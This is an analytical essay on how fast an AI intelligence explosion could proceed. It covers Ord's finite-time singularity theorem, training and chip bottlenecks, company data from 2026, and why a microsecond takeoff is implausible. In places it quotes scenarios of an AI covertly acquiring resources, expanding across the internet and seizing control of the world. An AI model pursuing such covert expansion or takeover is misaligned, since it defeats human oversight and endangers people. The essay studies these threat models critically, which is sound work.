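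He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. If it fails, the generation times add up to infinity, so only finitely many rounds finish before any date, and finitely many finite gains can't produce an infinity. If the second condition fails, the gains add up to a finite total, so *A* stays below some finite level forever. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit before a certain date and carry *A* past every finite level.

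The gains don't have to grow for their total to be infinite. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1/*n* in the *n*th round, the slowly growing sum that Yampolskiy used in his argument with Walsh. The requirement on generation times is much stricter, because they must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec found the threshold for the speed explosion around the turn of the century. If each round takes two years of work at the first generation's speed, and the *n*th generation of machines is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, the rounds add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they add up to infinity, even though the machines get faster without limit.

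Ord illustrates how sharp the threshold is by comparing two imaginary processes. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>A</sup>, but *A* never becomes infinite because the rounds take infinitely long in total. In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, but *A* becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, the total length of all the rounds.

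The theorem is correct, but these examples show that reaching infinity in a finite time is different from growing fast. If both processes start at 1, the one that never becomes infinite passes 10<sup>600</sup> after four rounds, which take about two years and one month. The other has gained only about 2 after four rounds and about 14 after a million. The process without a singularity is therefore much more worrying as a route to sudden takeoff.

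### Why measurements can't settle the matter

The same two processes show why nobody could tell from data which kind of growth was under way. A million rounds take 14.4 years in total if round *n* takes 1/*n* years, and 13.5 years if it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years. An observer would have to tell them apart from rough measurements of a handful of rounds, and then assume that the pattern continued forever.

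Ord's mathematical reason is that whether a sum or an integral is finite depends on the entire course of growth, and unusually fast growth in one period can make up for slow growth in another. Suppose researchers found that AI capability had grown by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the economists' equation, rising growth rates mean that *r* is above 1 and that *A* will become infinite in a finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* grows roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with *t* in months, so it increases more than a thousandfold in the first year but never becomes infinite.

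Measuring *r* is still worthwhile, and Ord counts a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether *r* is changing and how short generation times can become. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the two main stages of training: initial training on large amounts of text and later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check.

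### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

A small fixed delay in each round keeps the speed explosion from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that manufacturing takes up a tenth of the first two-year round, or 73 days, and never gets any faster. Design takes 1.8 years at first and halves in each round, as before. The first round takes two years, the second 1.1, the third 0.65, and later rounds approach 73 days. Twenty doublings now take 7.6 years instead of just under four, but the designers still end up a million times as fast as they were.

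Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because the fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, affect only a small part of what makes AI research productive. The range of real generation times is a separate empirical question. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, he expects growth to go through four phases.

At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. In the example with chips, this phase covers roughly the first six or seven rounds. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. In the example, capability then doubles five times a year, which is a factor of 32. Eventually capability levels off near a ceiling.

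If each round added a fixed amount instead of multiplying by a fixed factor, growth in the third phase would be linear. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, but it depends on an untested assumption about future research.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of physics. Ord lists several lower ones, including the best that a silicon chip or a neural network could do and the lack of training data for some skills. An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions with different starting points might therefore end at different levels.

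The phases are a sensible way to combine the mathematical models with the physical delays. A model with *r* above 1 could describe the second phase well and then fail once rounds stopped getting shorter. Growth could therefore appear to be heading for infinity for years without reaching it.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

A quantity can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers measure reliability by the average time a system runs between failures. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in every 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in every 1,000. If a system's accuracy reaches 100%, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

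Ord compares this to a mistake in the early study of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. Changing coordinates removed that infinity but not the one at the centre.

The same caution applies to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest tasks in METR's test take people about 16 hours, so the test can't measure horizons far beyond that. Even if the test had endlessly long tasks, an infinite horizon would mean only that the model could do the kinds of computer work in the test with perfect reliability. The model might still learn slowly from new experience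 or lack creativity. An infinite horizon would also do little to shorten generation times, because it measures the length of tasks a model can complete rather than how fast it works.

Effective compute is a harder case, because it does affect the speed of research. But Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off on other tasks.

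Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove an infinity. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of playing strength, so their playing strength has grown roughly exponentially. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too. Researchers can disagree about which of the two scales is right and still agree about whether there is a singularity.

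### How much depends on the infinity

People who use the growth equation could reply that the theorem refutes something they never claimed. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He accepts that an equation can be useful over a limited range, as an exponential is for a population that will eventually run out of food. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the equation could be wrong about the last few weeks and still describe most of the growth correctly.

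Models of software progress allow a rough check of this reply. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered an AI making small changes that let its successor train and run slightly faster. Ord confirms that this would produce an infinity if the improvements continued forever and met Moravec's threshold. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the improvements would do so, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum.

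A companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much training would slow self-improvement. Its best guess is that, if training took no time, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times for the pace of progress to double (an *r* of 1.2). To keep accelerating, developers would also have to halve the training time each time the pace doubled. They could do this by using one more doubling in efficiency to shorten training instead of improving the model. The pace would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

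That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training runs still last 100 or 30 days. Part of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and the rest to continually retraining the AI. The first column gives the number of times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles.

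| Doublings needed | Months to "infinity" without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In what it calls a rough note, Forethought estimates that retraining makes an intelligence explosion two to three and a half times as long. It says that capabilities would reach some other limit before infinity. The note leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools, which might make progress faster.

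If each generation of improvement took some minimum time, none of the cases in the table would reach infinity in a finite time. But most of the growth comes well before the infinite point. In the eight-month case, the growth equation gives a thousandfold gain at about 6.4 months and a millionfold gain at about 7.7. Software would reach the estimated ceiling of 13 orders of magnitude only a few hours before the infinite point. The continuous model could be roughly right for the first thousandfold gain if developers can apply improvements without long training runs. Its prediction for the last few hours is not believable, because it requires several doublings in less time than a large training run is likely to take.

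A model can also set a limit from the start on how good software can get, as Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) does. They hold computing power constant, make AI labour proportional to the level of software, and ask how many years of progress at recent rates would fit into one year. In a forum post of the same title, they put the chance of more than three years of progress at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%. These judgements concern finite growth, so Ord's theorem does not affect them.

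Ord warns against taking comfort from the theorem. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and respond to problems, even though the growth rate had stopped rising.

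## How short one round of self-improvement could be

Ord's theorem, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, rules out infinite growth if rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length, but progress would still be far faster with one-day rounds than with one-year rounds.

How short a round can be depends on what the AI is improving. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips, or working with robots to build more chips. Each kind of improvement takes some time to reach the AI.

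| What changes | Delay in early 2025 | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Seconds to make, up to days to test | Running the tests |
| An existing model, through further training | Days or longer | Sequential computation and preparing material |
| A new large model | About three months, plus the research before it | Computing power for training and experiments |
| Chip technology | Many months | Manufacturing |
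| Chip factories | Years | Construction, equipment and people |

Software has the shortest delays and needs no physical work, so Forethought expects AI to take over software research first and chip production last.

### Prompts, tools and further training

The quickest way to improve an AI system is to change its instructions or give it a new tool, such as a search tool, rather than change its weights. An AI can make these changes to itself in seconds, but finding out whether they helped takes longer. If the test is a programming task that takes the system an hour, getting the result takes at least an hour.

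Small improvements are also hard to tell from luck. Suppose a new prompt raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 attempts with each prompt. With enough chips, all 10,000 attempts could run at once and finish in an hour, but those chips wouldn't be available for anything else.

Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes days rather than months because it involves much less computation than training a new one. Some of that computation has to happen in sequence. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. If each attempt takes an hour, and the model needs 100 updates that each use attempts by its latest version, the round takes at least 100 hours. Developers can save some of this time by training the model on attempts by slightly older versions.

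### Training a new model

A leading model took about three months to train in early 2025, mainly because developers didn't have enough chips to finish sooner.

Experiments use even more computing power than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly contribute to a public product.

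This helps explain why new models come out less often than training times alone would allow. Forethought's March 2025 note on retraining put the time between leading models at one to two years, so a three-month training run was between an eighth and a quarter of the round. Even with continual retraining, better methods take a while to improve the AI. In the note's model of a sudden start, training methods become four times as efficient in the first 60 days. By then, the AI has received only about 60% more effective training, because the new training is added to a run that had already lasted 100 days.

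The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI researchers would need fewer experiments. It predicted that research effort would increase a millionfold but that progress would speed up only about tenfold, because the researchers would have to share limited computing power. It therefore ruled out an "overnight" intelligence explosion but expected a decade of progress in a year or less.

The essay's case for the tenfold increase is that AI researchers would waste less computing power. They could check their code for bugs before running anything, which by its estimate would cut computing use on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. They could also learn to predict results and skip experiments not worth running. Some important experiments are also small. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight chips for a few days.

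The essay also includes a good counterargument from James Bradbury, a friend of its author. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if extra researchers helped so much, these academics should contribute more to progress at the leading companies than they do. One likely reason they don't is that they lack the companies' computing power, which would suggest that AI systems doing research would soon run short of it too.

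Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies can easily make this substitution, many AI researchers could keep making progress with a fixed number of chips, but if they can't, most of the new researchers would end up waiting for experiments. Both economists later worked with Cunningham on the paper that describes the findings as inconclusive, so the tenfold figure is still a guess.

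Training material may also become harder to get. Developers now improve it by paying experts for examples or by asking AI to reproduce software that people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that these sources run out above human level, and that AI would then have to make better material from scratch. It argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human material. That seems right for tasks whose answers a program can check quickly. But if checking an answer takes a month, making good training material takes at least a month.

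### Chips and factories

A chip's layers have to be added one after another, and extra workers can't change that. The delay also depends on which part of the process is new. A factory can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia straight away. A better lithography machine, which projects the chip's pattern onto silicon, takes longer because someone has to build and install it first. Advances in basic materials can take longer still.

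If AI needs much more hardware to keep improving, these delays could matter more than any other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers an example in which AI far beyond human level needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the world has twice as much computing power as human-level AI needs when that AI arrives, supply still has to grow fiftyfold. At the continuous growth rate of 25% a year that Burtsev assumes, this takes almost 16 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the same growth takes a little over three years. At either rate, a takeoff that needed this much hardware could not finish in days.

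Robots that built factories and more robots could make hardware grow faster, a process some writers call an industrial explosion. US manufacturing gives a rough estimate of the starting speed. In 2022, manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all their output had been new factories and machines, their buildings and equipment would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year, although most existing factories aren't equipped to make factory machinery.

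The doubling time would fall as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, production has to double between one and five times before costs halve. Suppose robots need three doublings, and that halving their cost also halves the doubling time. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. After 21 doublings, which take almost six years, there are about two million times as many robots, and their number doubles in under three days. The calculation assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate and that materials never run short.

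Materials could limit very fast copying in particular. In the discussion under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, one commenter suggests that ideal self-copying machines might double every 100 seconds, and that they could extract uranium from the sea and build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another commenter points out that seawater contains only about 3 micrograms of uranium per litre. At that concentration, the machines would have to process roughly two cubic kilometres of water for a single bomb, and half the volume of the Mediterranean for a million. (The comment gives 18 cubic kilometres per bomb because of an arithmetic error.) Moving the water would take most of the machines' time, however fast they could copy themselves.

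### Could effective compute double in a day?

In Forethought's essay, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that despite all these delays, AI progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as it has been recently. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. If it doubled every day, it would grow that much in ten days. They present this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast, and point out weaknesses in the argument for each loop.

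On software, the essay argues that developers could make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. It cites estimates by Epoch AI that selected improvements of this kind had the same effect as multiplying effective compute by 5 to 30. That is between two and five doublings, so AI researchers would have to find another improvement of that size every two to five days to keep up one doubling a day. The essay accepts that such improvements would eventually become harder to find, after which progress would depend on how long it took to train new models. Rounds could therefore get longer, unless AI had shortened training by then.

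They are unsure whether chip technology could double in a day. If factories could make chips in a day, they see no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't improve as fast as software. The answer then depends on how fast chips can be produced, and here they give the example of fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Every new fly has a brain, so a kind of computer already reproduces that quickly in nature.

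One weakness of the example, which they acknowledge, is that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and hardware that can might take longer to make. They reply that evolution probably didn't find the fastest possible way to copy computing hardware. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how to copy hardware faster. Flies also feed on material that other organisms have already made, while a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and some of the most complicated machines in the world.

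The software argument is the strongest of these because it is based on something developers already do. It gives more support to a short burst of very fast progress than to months of daily doublings.

### The part that stays slow

Under Amdahl's law, even a small part of a process that can't be sped up limits how short the whole process can be. Suppose a round of improvement takes 90 days and 5% of that time can't be shortened, perhaps because it goes to a safety test, a physical measurement or a decision that people insist on making themselves. The round will take at least 4.5 days, however fast everything else becomes.

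| How much faster the other 95% becomes | Length of the round |
|---|---|
| No change | 90 days |
| 10 times | 13 days |
| 100 times | 5.4 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.5 days and 7 seconds |

If each round of self-improvement took 4.5 days, effective compute would have to grow about 23-fold per round to double every day. If each round took 90 days, it would have to grow about 10<sup>27</sup>-fold per round. Daily doubling therefore requires rounds of at most a few days, unless single rounds bring enormous gains.

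The fixed part could shrink. A better test might take an hour instead of four days, and a company in a hurry could skip the test. *Situational Awareness* applies similar reasoning to research that AI can only partly do. If AI does 70% of the work, the people doing the other 30% soon limit how fast the research goes. It predicts that this would delay an intelligence explosion by only a couple of years, because AI would learn to do the remaining tasks as well.

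Critics of a fast takeoff give several reasons to think the slow part is large. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that research projects don't run on a scale of hours, based partly on the history of human research, but it gives other reasons too. An advanced AI would probably have many specialised parts, and getting them to work together would take trial and error. New technologies need prototypes and experiments on real physical systems, which are often too complicated to simulate. Large projects also need buildings, supplies and legal permits.

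These are good reasons to expect slow rounds of improvement in chips and factories. They apply less to AI software, because its experiments are computations, and an AI company that already has a data centre can run them without building anything.

The essay's argument is stronger where it separates the time an AI takes to learn from the time developers take to produce its successor. A commenter makes a similar point by quoting the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says a system often goes from "really lame" to "really awesome" within days during training. Christiano thinks this is almost no evidence about the speed of takeoff, because that depends on how much better the finished system is than the one before it.

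Sandberg once asked an email list what would limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven factors: economic growth, the availability of investment, gathering information by experiment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and light-speed delays. In the IEET article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that none of them is likely to prevent an explosion.

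Loosemore and Goertzel's reply on light-speed delays is convincing. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, so a machine with a similar design could exchange them a thousand times as often before the speed of light became a problem. Sandberg himself estimates that a mind a thousand times as fast as ours could extend over 30 kilometres. Loosemore and Goertzel make much the same argument about bandwidth within a single AI. They think bandwidth between AIs would matter little because researchers can divide most of the work into separate problems. They also expect governments and companies to invest heavily in the first human-level AI.

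They are less persuasive about experiments. They argue that research laboratories complain about the shortage of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both were limiting science at once. But it would be no coincidence for a laboratory to be short of good scientists and also spend months waiting for results. They are right that cleverer scientists might find quicker experiments, though they admit that nobody can tell in advance which experiments have a quicker version.

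Their reply on software is that an AI could develop faster hardware if it found its own software too complex to improve. That would keep the explosion going, but each round would take many months or years instead of days or months. They also accept that if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, the shortage of machines to copy it onto would slow the early stages.

Loosemore and Goertzel can accept these delays because they don't require an explosion to be fast. They have in mind an increase to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, and they would call it an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. Their replies are a reasonable defence of that claim, but they barely narrow down how long a round would take.

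### Evidence from 2026

AI companies don't routinely publish their generation times, and the gaps between their major releases are only a rough substitute. Epoch AI dates GPT-4 to March 2023, GPT-5 to August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra to September 2026, gaps of 29 and 13 months. Other gaps are much shorter. ARC Prize published reasoning-test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later.

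Release dates can make a round of self-improvement look shorter or longer than it is. A new version may be an existing model with some further training, so a two-month gap doesn't show that developers can research and train a new large model in two months. But a company's researchers can start using a new model before the public does, which makes the real round shorter than the gap between releases.

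Companies have published more about how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, and that this speeds up the work. It also says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

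These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who led the work. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that a round is much shorter. If that work had taken 26% of the time and now took none, and everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger, but we can't calculate how much larger from the 26% figure.

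Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback more directly. They calculate how much AI improvements would have to raise the productivity of AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their calculation, each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents has been about 9% per point, so the feedback is roughly three-fifths as strong as it would need to be.

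They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but seems to be getting stronger. They base the 9% figure on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and call it a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation". Two of the economists write in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates are very loose and meant as a first draft, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

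An acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that relies on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If both use the same amount of computing power, making the improvable one a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by just under half, and further improvements to it barely help. Some programs are also close to their limits. One that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

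*Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that the more computing power and AI agents a company uses on a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. That is plausible for large teams of agents, but it doesn't establish how large the losses will be, and the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that the feedback is currently strengthening.

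The strength of the feedback and the length of a round are separate quantities, and Burtsev's model shows how they combine. He defines a number *R* that compares how much a small improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If *R* is above 1, small gains grow from one round to the next. If τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research, then however much research a company does, a small gain can't grow faster than at the rate

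ln(*R*)/τ

If *R* is 2 and τ is half a year, a small gain doubles at most once every six months. Adding researchers or chips doesn't raise this limit unless it also changes *R* or τ. If the delay τ fell to a week, the gain could double every week.

Burtsev has no measurements of *R*, and he chose the half-year delay as a plausible illustration. In his simulations with very strong feedback, the AI goes from human level to far beyond it in 0.45 years, slightly less than the delay, because improvements from before it reached human level are still taking effect. So even if no round could be shorter than six months, that rise could still happen within a single round.

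## Whether a takeoff could take microseconds

A rise that fits inside a single round could be as short as that round. However, no scholarly work appears to predict that a whole takeoff might be over in microseconds (millionths of a second). The idea may seem plausible because a computer completes an operation in less than a nanosecond. It comes from informal writing, where even the shortest times given are far longer than a microsecond.

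### Where the idea comes from

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in his 1993 essay on the singularity that the old rules might vanish "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He was describing how the change would look to people. Even a literal blink takes at least a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds.

Yudkowsky went further in a short 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. He expected a slow stage, perhaps a generation long, in which better technology and better minds would improve each other. Then a program able to rewrite itself would take over, and this last stage "can take a fraction of a second". The figure covers only software rewriting itself, and he gave no calculation for it.

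In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) based his reasoning on what he called a series of educated guesses. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent on the same computers. The AI keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large, but gets stuck if the gains shrink. He expected an AI to get stuck below human level until it understood its own design, and then to pass human level in a "sharp snap upwards". He accepted that an unlucky balance of intelligence, efficiency and computing power could hold it at human level for years, though he thought no more than ten.

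This argument is a reason to expect a sudden rise, but it can't be used to estimate how long the rise would take. It relates the size of one gain to the size of the next, and it works equally well whether each gain takes a nanosecond or a month.

When another member of a mailing list asked for a stronger argument than analogy, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He added that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences to compare it with. Nobody had built the system, so his answer can't support an estimate of takeoff time in seconds.

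In other messages from those years, Yudkowsky gave longer times. In 1999 he imagined a self-improving AI with a worldwide computer network and a connected nanotechnology laboratory, and wrote that everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic". In 2001 he estimated that the physical part, obtaining molecular machinery by ordering proteins, would take "three or four days with FedEx", or one or two days if the AI could spend millions of dollars unnoticed.

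The closest thing to a general argument for microseconds is on the *Intelligence explosion* page of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The page describes a hard takeoff as one in which technological progress drops to "the characteristic timescale of transistors". Taken literally, that would be nanoseconds or less. But a transistor's switching time is the length of a single operation, and inferring the length of a takeoff from it requires several more assumptions.

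### What would have to be true

A microsecond takeoff requires all of these:

1. An operation takes less than a nanosecond.
2. A useful improvement needs only a few operations in sequence.
3. A few such improvements are enough to go from human level to far beyond it.
4. Nothing has to wait for the world outside the machine.

A fission bomb does meet all four conditions. Each round of its chain reaction takes about ten nanoseconds. If the number of neutrons doubles each round, it takes about 80 rounds, or less than a microsecond, to produce as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But each round is a single collision, all the fuel is already in place, and the reaction doesn't require any discoveries.

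Computers already meet the condition on operations, but the condition on improvements is much harder to meet. A three-gigahertz chip completes 3,000 cycles in a microsecond, so ten rounds of improvement would have 300 cycles each. Fetching one number from main memory typically takes about that long. A program can change one of its own settings within 300 cycles, but it has to run the new version to find out whether the change helped.

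Faster components would help less than one might expect. Suppose a machine imitates a brain whose neurons fire 100 times a second, and needs 1,000 switches in a row for each firing, the figure used in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At one switch per cycle of a three-gigahertz chip, a microsecond would hold about 0.03 seconds of human-like thought. With components that switch in a picosecond, the same microsecond would hold ten seconds of thought. To take off in a microsecond, even the faster machine would have to redesign itself completely in the time a person takes to read two or three sentences.

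Suppose the step from human level to superintelligence takes only as much research as one person could do in 1,000 years. If the 100 million AI researchers described in *Situational Awareness* could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 30 seconds at ten times human speed. To finish in a microsecond, each would have to think about 300 million times as fast as a person. Each would do the equivalent of about five minutes of human thought, and none could use another's results before the microsecond was over.

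A single discovery might conceivably be enough for a takeoff. Yudkowsky has cited the large difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, who share most of their DNA, as weak evidence that a few final changes can matter enormously. He also noted that evolution had time for many changes to add up, so there may have been no single decisive one. Even if there were one for AI, the search for it would be part of the takeoff and might take years of failed attempts.

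The condition on the outside world fails for any plan that uses other people's computers. Even at the speed of light, an AI couldn't get a reply within a microsecond from a computer more than 150 metres away, let alone take over machines on another continent. In Yudkowsky's own illustration of an AI expanding rapidly across the internet, it gains 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, which is 300 million microseconds.

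### The budget of one microsecond

A microsecond takeoff would have to use the hardware and energy already at one site. The table is based on a site that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and has chips that perform 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. That efficiency is generous for training, where today's chips reach roughly a fifth of it.

| Resource | Available in a microsecond | For comparison |
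|---|---|---|
| Cycles of a 3 GHz chip | 3,000 | Almost 900,000 pass while a very fast service writes one token |
| Distance light travels | 300 metres | One crossing of a large data centre |
| Energy | 1,000 joules | Warms a cup of water by one degree |
| Arithmetic | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a very large training run |

The last figure is Epoch AI's estimate, as of September 2025, for the largest training run with a published estimate. Newer runs may well be larger. The site in the table would need about 14 hours to do that much arithmetic, or almost three days at the efficiency chips reach in training. Even 14 hours is about 50 billion times longer than a microsecond.

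More electricity wouldn't solve this with today's chips. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, the run takes 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, about the energy of 12,000 tonnes of TNT. Using that energy within a microsecond would take 300 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and would destroy the machine.

At Landauer's limit, with the earlier ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, the one-gigawatt site would finish in about 17 milliseconds. Finishing in a microsecond would take 17 terawatts, roughly five times the world's average electricity consumption, but only for that microsecond. The total energy would be 17 megajoules, the same as burning half a litre of petrol. A tonne of silicon could absorb that and warm by only about 24 degrees, so it would not need cooling during the run. Real gates working at such speeds would need more than Landauer's minimum, but the energy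 limits do not strictly rule out a computation of this size in a microsecond.

For today's training methods, the speed of light is the stricter limit. The earlier example of a run on 15 trillion tokens needs 1.5 billion sequential matrix multiplications. Fitting them into a microsecond leaves less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) for each, during which light travels 0.2 micrometres. If the parts of the model have to exchange results between multiplications, the machine can be no wider than that. A silicon cube that wide contains about 400 million atoms, far fewer than the model's 750 billion weights.

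Later research suggests that batches nine times as large might work. They would allow a cube nine times as wide, but it would still have fewer atoms than the model has weights. No energy supply would change this, so a microsecond training run would need a different way of learning, with far fewer sequential steps.

A better learning method might also need far less arithmetic. Davidson and his co-authors guessed that AI software could become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient. With all of that gain, the site could do the work of the 14-hour run in five nanoseconds. But a software-driven takeoff consists largely of discovering such methods, so an AI that started with them would already be most of the way through the takeoff. Without them, it would have to search for them using today's methods.

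An AI could avoid the training run by rewriting its code or adjusting its weights directly. Running a model with a trillion weights takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is enough for 5,000 tokens. But the site couldn't generate even one token in time, because the fastest service described earlier takes about 290 microseconds per token, and a single exchange of results between chips takes about 1.5 microseconds.

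### Other things the claim might mean

Someone who speaks of a microsecond takeoff may mean only the end of it. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the 47th round is the first to take less than a microsecond. If each round also doubles the designers' speed, the 47th adds about as much speed as all the earlier rounds combined. On a graph with a linear scale, half of the rise up to that point would therefore seem to happen in under a microsecond.

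By then the process would have been running for almost four years, and the designers would be working about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> times as fast as at the start. That speed-up requires 46 doublings, but Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter allow fewer than 20 doublings in component speed. At least 26 would have to come from doing the same thinking in fewer steps.

Switching on an already trained model would not count as an instant takeoff under Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on whether the public can use the model. A company might finish training a much better model, load it onto its chips and leave it idle until an engineer changes one setting. The change could take nanoseconds and look to users like an instant leap, but the rise in ability would have happened during the preceding months of research and training.

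The claim could also be about a single decisive act. In a debate about slow takeoff, Yudkowsky said that he expects economic growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". This is probably the shortest time that a well-known writer on the subject has given for a catastrophe, and it is still three million microseconds. It also excludes the time an AI would need to become capable of such an act and put the means in place. Yudkowsky estimated that obtaining molecular machinery would take a matter of days.

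In the same debate, he speaks of an AI consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days. No AI could do this in microseconds, because light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune.

### The durations that forecasters give

Writers who give a duration for takeoff usually say what would set its pace. Bostrom's "fast" category, from minutes to days, rests on a simple equation quoted in *Superintelligence 6*:

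rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies most of the effort and improvement stays easy, the rate keeps rising. The equation allows any speed because it doesn't include a minimum time for testing or building anything. Bostrom uses "fast" to name a scenario, not to predict that takeoff will last minutes.

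In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the scenario Yudkowsky preferred in their debates as a single machine in a basement that becomes powerful enough "over a weekend" to take over the world. He adds that Yudkowsky never defined this class of scenarios precisely.

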